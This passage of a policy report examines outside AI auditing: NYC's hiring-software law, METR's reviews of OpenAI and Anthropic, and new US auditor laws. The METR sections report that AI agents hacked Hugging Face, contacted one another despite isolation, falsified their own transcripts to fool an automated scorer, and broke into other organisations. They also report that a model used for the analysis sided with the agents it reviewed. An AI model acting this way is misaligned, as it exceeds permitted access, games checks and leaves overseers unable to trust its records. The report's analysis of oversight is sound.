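In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

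The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted its results. The department had not followed its own written procedures for such reviews, nor had it consulted the city's technology office, although it could have. All 32 companies had published an audit, so even a perfect review would not have caught an employer that had published nothing.

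The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that companies renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. However, it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

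The city's reply doesn't address the problem Wright and colleagues identified. Few complaints may mean that few employers break the law, or that applicants can't tell when one does. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that it allows proactive enforcement. Both have a point, because the law doesn't make the city wait for a complaint but also doesn't expressly let it demand an employer's records.

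Enforcement in 2026 therefore still depends mainly on complaints, though the city has promised to handle them better. DLA Piper told employers in January to prepare for more investigations and higher penalties. DLA Piper sells legal advice on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt's firm sells help with the audits, so both benefit if employers expect a crackdown.

### Moral hazard or bad drafting?

Employers' decisions that the law does not apply to them involve both its drafting and moral hazard. Coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives a score, which outsiders cannot observe. An employer that gives the score little weight is following the rules, but playing down the score's importance to avoid publishing a bad result is moral hazard, because rejected applicants bear most of the harm. Commissioning an audit and then hiding it is also moral hazard. Wright and colleagues would remove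 much of this discretion by covering any system that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result.

When auditors measure only what the law names, the fault lies mostly in how the law was drafted. An auditor who correctly reports an impact ratio of 0.84 has done what the city asked, even if the program discriminates against older applicants. Paying the auditor from a public fund would not broaden the audit. But where the rules leave room for choice, such as which records to include, a conflict of interest could also bias the result.

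The city relies on complaints because its resources are limited and because the law depends on job applicants noticing violations they can't see. This reliance is not itself moral hazard on the employers' part, but it makes moral hazard worse, because an employer that hides an audit runs little risk of discovery.

### What the law achieved

Defenders of the law can point to the market it created for auditing algorithms and the information it put on the public record about hiring tools. Some vendors published audits even though the law did not require them to, presumably because customers wanted reassurance. This supports the argument that reputation can encourage openness. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the work had prompted clients to keep better records and discuss how they used AI. One saw the law as a flawed but necessary first attempt.

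Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think its most useful effect may be to make employers consider whether they need these tools. Bamberger hoped for a similar effect from attention regulation, and a purely symbolic exercise would not achieve it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Whether applicants there are better off depends on how fairly the employer's recruiters treat them, which the law does not require anyone to measure.

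## METR's assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Unlike New York's bias auditors, who depend on their clients' fees, it takes no money from the companies it assesses. But it needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model or find out what a model did inside the company's systems. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 is therefore a good test of how much pressure an assessor faces when the companies don't pay it.

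### No fee, but free credits

METR's policy allows it to accept free credits for running a developer's models. These are less corrupting than a fee, because METR can't pay salaries with them and its staff gain nothing by using more. They still matter, because without them METR would have to raise money to run the models or do less testing.

The developer also controls the next invitation. The inequality for rating agencies can be adapted to an assessor that charges nothing. Such an assessor gains by softening a finding when

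*cV* > *dR*

where *V* is the value of future access, *c* is how much a harsh finding raises the chance of losing it, *d* is the chance that someone exposes the softening, and *R* is the damage to the assessor's reputation if that happens. *V* doesn't have to be selfish. An assessor who cares only about public safety might decide that seeing the next three models is worth more than one blunt paragraph about this one. And *d* is usually low, because few outsiders ever see the same evidence.

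Some developers have also had power over the text of assessments. METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. It said that no other report on its website at the time had been subject to this requirement.

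A right of approval is more dangerous than a right to redact secrets, because a redacted report is still published, while readers may never learn that a blocked one existed. Suppose an assessor writes ten honest reports, seven reassuring and three worrying, and developers block two of the worrying ones. Seven of the eight published reports, or 88%, are then reassuring, compared with 70% of all ten. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI changed METR's conclusions about GPT-5, but if OpenAI had blocked the report, there would be no public evidence at all.

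### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, METR called for outsiders to investigate such cases. The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and open the most serious incidents to a deeper inquiry into the agents' "motives".

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, and the work began that evening. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms in unusual detail. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits.

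OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. It gave them about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. Its staff had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the collection, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second draft they also pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and had talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

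To check whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. If OpenAI had kept back a tenth of the transcripts, about ten of the messages would have had no matching transcript. The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The messages also came from OpenAI, which weakens the check, but to hide some of the agents, OpenAI would have had to remove them consistently from two very large collections.

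The investigators had to take some of OpenAI's statements on trust. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that they weren't, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said it had barred its own researchers from using the model too.

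### What OpenAI kept out of the inquiry

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, choosing the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. That is a sensible limit for an inquiry into the attacks on Hugging Face, but the agents kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure afterwards, and no outsider was to examine that later activity.

The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the cybersecurity test had contributed to the misbehaviour, and it had. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken in the way the instructions demand, and an agent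 with an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it also puts some of the blame on the test.

The excluded questions were more uncomfortable for OpenAI, and most were the kind airline passengers would expect a crash inquiry to cover. METR had proposed examining how training produces such behaviour, whether an incident belongs to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but all three were out of scope. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

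OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details about how the main model was trained and used.

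The report opens with a statement that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This partly solves the problem of secrecy, because readers who can't judge the missing material themselves still learn whether someone who has seen it thinks it matters.

The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they explain that METR depends on good relationships with companies and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. This is *V* in the inequality above, and the investigators acknowledged its influence openly, which few auditors in Gujarat or analysts at the rating agencies did.

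### An OpenAI model as research assistant

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was three million, the collection held almost four billion tokens, or roughly three billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need nearly a century to finish. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

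GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was analyzing. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the action.

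The analysis agents also made plainer mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have. They expected its summaries to describe the agents too charitably or to exaggerate how impressive they were.

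Biased software is a different problem from a biased assessor, and it would remain even if a government paid the investigators. Another developer's model would at least have avoided the problem of using a model to evaluate copies of itself. But the transcripts contained OpenAI's research secrets, and OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's model to process them.

### OpenAI's account and the investigators'

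In OpenAI's earlier account, as The Decoder summarised it in July, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to focus more on how the test was scored. Many already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to pass the cheating off as honest work.

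Tampering with the record of their own actions is more worrying than theft, because it means the agents were working against a check on their behaviour. At least 20% of the agents in the collection showed clear interest in doing this, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to fool the automated scorer, not people.

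On other matters, OpenAI disclosed more than the inquiry did. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, its staff said that agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and described the later compromise of the company's own systems. The public therefore learned of these events even though the inquiry excluded them, but had only OpenAI's word for what happened. OpenAI also published a report that drew partly on the investigators' findings, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication and were not responsible for checking its claims.

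### How independent the inquiry was

Critics praised the investigators' work but objected to calling it independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the evidence, could black out parts of the result, and could decline to invite anyone next time. It also got good publicity from having outsiders investigate. Some critics wanted AI companies to face something like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence from manufacturers and publish without their permission. Others thought that an investigation of this size was too small for the incident, and that relying on GPT-5.6 Sol would be disastrous if models ever set out to protect one another.

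Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own staff were still investigating, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and supplied more data on request. Without the inquiry, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what had happened.

Both sides are right about the facts but disagree about what to make of them, and the two extra visits show why. The visits greatly improved the report, and they happened because OpenAI agreed to them. A company with more to hide could have stopped after the first two days, leaving the investigators to publish either a thinner report full of warnings about missing data or nothing. Because the precedent depends on a company's goodwill, it is least reliable when an inquiry is most needed.

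### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports for flaws in Anthropic's argument, a different role from the one it had at OpenAI.

One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm in secret, and that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much damage. It also argues that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe flaw that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. If a model misbehaves only in certain situations, Anthropic argues, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe. Each claim is a separate layer of protection, so the argument can still hold if one of them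 is weak.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July was low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The argument from limited abilities weakens as models become more capable.

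They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, which may be the more serious criticism. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that the company's methods clear 95% of safe models. A clean result would lower the chance of danger to only 7.6% if the methods also clear 70% of dangerous models, but to 1.2% if they clear just 10%. Readers of a reassuring report therefore need to know how likely the company's methods are to clear a dangerous model.

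Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not run tests or interview staff for the review. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not alter their conclusions.

### What the public versions left out

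Because METR read the internal version, it could tell whether the public one gave a fair impression. The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and they led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help people or models evade it. But withholding them still made the safeguards look better to the public than they were.

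A second gap concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the public report described the work as significantly faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

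Both descriptions are true of 1.97. This is a much milder case than the Gujarat auditors' invented readings, because Anthropic had an estimate and reported which side of the line it fell on. But a reader of the public report would not have guessed how close the estimate was to the line. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

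METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. So an assessor with no legal power can sometimes get a developer to correct what it tells the public.

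### From a veto to a desk in the building

METR's terms differed from one assessment to the next. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report.

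| Assessment | What METR worked from | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model before its release, and confidential information | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Each company approved the non-public evidence that appeared |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | Transcripts, messages and interviews | OpenAI could redact, but not hide the general scope and terms |
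| Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Anthropic on automated research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive other internal data | Anthropic could redact, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether it mattered |

The last row reflects a change of policy. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions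 of some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banks because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the task and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also houses some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. At least one METR researcher has also left to measure AI progress at OpenAI.

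The objection about authority is sound, though German bank supervisors had plenty of authority and still missed the bias in the banks' models. METR may have a better chance of spotting such a bias by working in the developer's office than by reading a finished report. But its staff may also come to see Anthropic's problems as Anthropic does, much as Bamberger thought stock analysts came to share the outlook of the companies they followed, and a redaction clause would not reveal this.

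Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions the idea of verification itself. An auditor can confirm a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the accounts should contain. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and developers don't make standard claims that an outsider could mark true or false. Cotra argues that people can't develop such standards if they have to rely on judgments whose basis they can't see. An assessor with excellent access who publishes only a verdict would therefore help less than one who could publish the evidence.

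### Where the pressure falls

METR's reports criticized the developers it depended on, which suggests that such dependence does not by itself make assessors dishonest. METR told the public that Anthropic's case was inadequate, that its monitoring was weaker than it looked, and that its models might have passed a warning threshold. METR and Redwood also published evidence that agents at OpenAI had tried to falsify their own records. Auditors under Gujarat's old rules reported almost nothing of the kind about the factories that hired them. METR's reputation, its donors and the convictions of its staff evidently helped keep it honest, as defenders of delegation would expect.

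The developers' influence is easier to see in what METR could examine. OpenAI excluded the question of how its training had produced the agents' behaviour, and candid answers to seven other questions can't make up for that. For the October review, Anthropic supplied the evidence and the argument, so METR could criticise both but had little chance of finding what Anthropic had overlooked. A narrow scope can mislead the public about as much as a soft conclusion can, without anyone lying.

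There are two reasons not to be too confident about METR's candour. First, the public sees only the reports that developers allowed to be published, and until recently developers could have blocked some of them. Second, METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic on the central question of whether the risk was low, from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) to the reviews of autumn 2026. Anthropic may have been right each time, but without a record of catastrophes to compare with the forecasts, nobody can show whether a slight bias played a part.

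Outside access can also uncover problems before the assessor has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the first three of four break-ins by its models at other organisations. In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The prospect of outside review had the effect Bamberger hoped for from attention regulation.

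### The cost of looking

A dangerous-capability test can be cheap, like AISI's $168 runs against its hardest simulated network. Working out what 1,200 agents did over several days is far more expensive. The $400,000 in credits came to about $67,000 for each day at OpenAI. At $400,000 each, outside inquiries into all 19 incidents OpenAI had published by mid-October would cost $7.6 million in computing alone, though most of the incidents were much simpler. A non-profit that refuses fees would have to raise that money from donors or accept it as credits from the company under investigation.

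Staff are even scarcer. METR had between 21 and 50 staff in January 2026, so the six at Anthropic would have been between 12% and 29% of the total. Sending six to each of the five model developers that signed the White House accord would take 30 people. Qualified evaluators could also earn far more at the companies they would be evaluating.

Short deadlines also weaken assessments. During their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators thought that a name that recurred in the messages referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it usually referred to a particular agent, which had organised much of the others' work. They could not repeat some of their earlier experiments on the fuller data, and they did not have time to find out exactly how the agents planned to use one of their main methods of deception.

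The developer also controls how fast an assessor can work. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million. If the transcripts totaled four billion tokens, reading them all once would have taken 100 minutes at the first limit and ten minutes at the last. The investigators had to reread the material for each new question, so the limit partly determined how many questions they could ask.

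## US laws that license or require AI auditors

METR examines OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies allow it. In 2026 several American states passed laws that could give outside assessment a stronger legal basis. Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year, while California and Connecticut will approve private bodies to assess AI systems for companies that choose to be assessed. None of these schemes will be running before July 2027, so for now they can be judged only by the wording of the laws and by how similar arrangements worked in other industries.

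### Regulatory markets and private governance

Much of this legislation draws on a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that legislatures know too little about AI to turn public demands into detailed rules, and that self-regulation doesn't hold companies to those demands. Under their proposal, the government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The government could revoke a regulator's licence if its clients fell short of those results.

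Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that opted in, and in return those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a non-profit, turned this approach into model legislation, as the law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026).

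There is a good case for these ideas. Like other private testing, they ease governments' shortage of specialists and can keep up with new models more easily than a statute can. Competing private regulators may find cheaper or better tests that officials would not have thought of, and one that assesses several developers can compare them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas private regulation would give that decision to an outside body.

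The government also needs less expertise if it can measure results. Suppose two private regulators oversee makers of self-driving cars, and the cars approved by one crash twice as often per mile as those approved by the other. Officials would see the difference within a year or two without understanding the cars' software.

### What the states enacted

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. From January 2028, they must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied.

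The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any significant departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose the auditor's own conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, and may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why. The developer may also redact the version that state officials receive on request.

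A critical report does not trigger a fine or stop a release. It could help the attorney general sue a developer for breaking its own framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. The audit therefore raises the chance of detection, *p*, but the penalty, *F*, stays small.

Checking that a developer obeyed the law is also narrower than checking that its model is safe. An auditor can easily approve a developer whose framework promises little. However, the same part of the Act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an ambitious auditor could insist on seeing the evidence behind a claim that a model is safe, though a cautious one could leave that out.

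Illinois avoids one weakness of New York City's law on hiring software, under which nobody could tell whether an employer without a published audit had broken the law. The Illinois audit requirement depends on a company's revenue and how much computing power it used for training. The state will publish a list of large developers that have registered, so anyone can notice if one of them fails to post an audit.

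California will regulate AI auditors without requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September and referred to recent AI incidents when he did so (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

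AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not review their own work or assign staff who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months. They also may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from working for the client for a year afterwards, but the legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor could apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

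Connecticut's pilot comes closest to a regulatory market. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs from July 2027. Each applicant proposes which risks it will assess, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. This is regulation as delegation, but the state gives the discretion to the assessor instead of the developer. The pilot runs until June 2030, but the department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it starts.

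| | Illinois | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an assessment? | Yes, the large ones, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The developer | The company | The company, from up to five IVOs |
| Who pays? | The developer may | The company may, at market rates for an IVO | The law does not specify |
| What does independence mean? | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and the fee does not depend on the result | No interest or relationship likely to impair judgment; an IVO's fee may not depend on the result | The IVO is a separate body with a policy on conflicts of interest |
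| Who sees the findings? | The public and the state, with redactions | The client; neither law requires publication | The state receives data and yearly reports; companies must take part "transparently", but the law does not list what they publish |
| What follows a bad report? | No automatic penalty, but the attorney general may sue | Nothing automatic; the auditor suggests repairs | The IVO can require repairs, or suspend or withdraw its approval |

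Virginia has only ordered a study. As introduced, its bill would have licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) instead requires the commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether licensing them is feasible, and to consider whether measurable indicators of the risks exist.

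### The federal bill

In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require assessments and license some of the assessors. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with a developer's size. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has revenue above $50 million would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of the Illinois wording for this audit, including the rules on fees and financial interests.

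Developers that have spent $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also have to retain an IVO, licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model, at first for up to 45 days. None of the state laws attaches such a direct consequence to an assessor's finding.

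The fines are also larger, at up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. In the example at the start of the report, releasing a model six months early was worth $200 million to its developer. Six months of maximum fines would total about $180 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But with a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine would be only $18 million.

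The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier audits, and its sponsors name the Illinois law as one of its targets. It would replace the Illinois audit with a similar federal one. But the bill is still far from becoming law. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

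### Would developers choose lenient assessors?

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay the bodies that certify them. Competition among these bodies would reward leniency, as it did among credit rating agencies before 2008, instead of improving the tests as intended.

Illinois and California bar a developer from making payment to an auditor or IVO conditional on a pass, but they do not stop the developer from declining to renew the contract after a harsh report. Suppose an audit firm charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep a client for four more years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing that client from 10% to 60%, it costs the firm $4 million in expected fees. The firm therefore has a reason to soften its report even if the developer makes no threats and no contract mentions the result.

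The Illinois law also leaves room for developers to shop for a favorable auditor, because the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the report. A developer that learns of unfavorable findings before receiving the report could dismiss the auditor, hire another and publish only the second firm's report. The Act does not require it to disclose the dismissal. American public companies, by contrast, must announce when their financial auditor leaves and disclose recent disagreements with it.

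The selection could be worse in California, because a company can skip an audit or keep it private. Customers would then see mostly favourable audits, as they did under New York City's law. A lawsuit might reveal an unfavourable one, but only after someone had been hurt.

Supporters reply that auditors have reputations to protect. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on several of these bills, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. Andersen's collapse probably frightened other accountants, but investors only learned that its work was bad because Enron ran out of money.

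Other auditors have survived similar failures. EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade before Wirecard collapsed in 2020. German authorities fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. EY remains one of the world's four largest accounting firms.

Whether reputation keeps certifiers strict also depends on who a bad assessment would harm. Weil points out that people who buy a certified toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want a strict certifier. A frontier developer's customers have less reason to pay extra for strict certification, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

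The argument that developers will choose lenient auditors therefore still largely holds under the laws as enacted. It is weakest in Illinois, where developers must publish the reports and rival experts can criticise them. A report that describes its methods and lists what the auditor examined is harder to fake than a certificate. The first auditors may also be non-profits such as METR, which has criticised the developers it depends on, though the law doesn't require developers to choose one.

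### The liability shield that California dropped

Weil's next objection concerns the liability shield. An early version of SB 813 included one, under which courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a private body approved by the attorney general had certified its model, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An injured person could still have won by overcoming that presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

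Later versions dropped the presumption. The legislature passed the bill on 30 August, although Weil had written on 29 July that it had failed that session. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no liability shield. Under it, an audit performed to an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. The clause refers only to whether an audit took place, not whether the company passed. A developer could cite the audit as a sign of care, and the injured person could try to use its findings against the developer.

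In Connecticut, a developer may use an IVO's approval as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but only for a risk that the state approved that IVO to assess. The developer cannot use the approval against the attorney general or a state agency. It loses the right to use the approval as evidence if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required repair. Illinois offers no protection from lawsuits.

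Weil worries that a shield replaces a broad reason to reduce risk with a narrow reason to do whatever earns the shield. For example, suppose a developer is considering two precautions that each cost $10 million. Better monitoring of its agents would prevent $30 million of expected harm, but the IVO doesn't require it. The IVO does require a training course for staff, which would prevent $2 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would buy the monitoring and skip the course. With a complete shield, it would buy the course and skip the monitoring, and the expected harm would be $28 million higher.

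A good independent verification organization (IVO) would put the monitoring on its list, so the size of this problem depends on how quickly IVOs learn about new dangers. Even without a liability shield, bankruptcy would keep any developer from paying for all the harm of a catastrophe. But a developer usually learns about dangers in its own models before anyone else, and a shield weakens its reason to act before the IVO catches up.

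This part of Weil's objection carries little weight against the laws that passed. However, Ball offered a shield to persuade developers to join a voluntary scheme. Without it, a developer in California that lets outsiders examine its weaknesses gets a piece of evidence and something to show customers. Developers that expect to pass are the most likely to accept, and they are probably not the ones that most need an assessment.

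### Who would check the IVOs?

Fathom wants to address lenient IVOs through licensing. In its statement on the FRONTIER Act, it praised the government's power to revoke a licence when an IVO's work "does not hold up in the field". Weil replies that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the IVOs' technical judgments. If the government had that expertise, it would have much less reason to outsource the assessments.

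Weil overstates this a little, since checking a sample takes far fewer people than doing all the work. If five developers released a total of 20 models a year, repeating one assessment in five would mean four repeats. The trial in Gujarat also repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings. Governments can hire people able to test frontier models, as Britain's AISI has done. A similarly capable public body might supervise private assessors even if it was too small to replace them.

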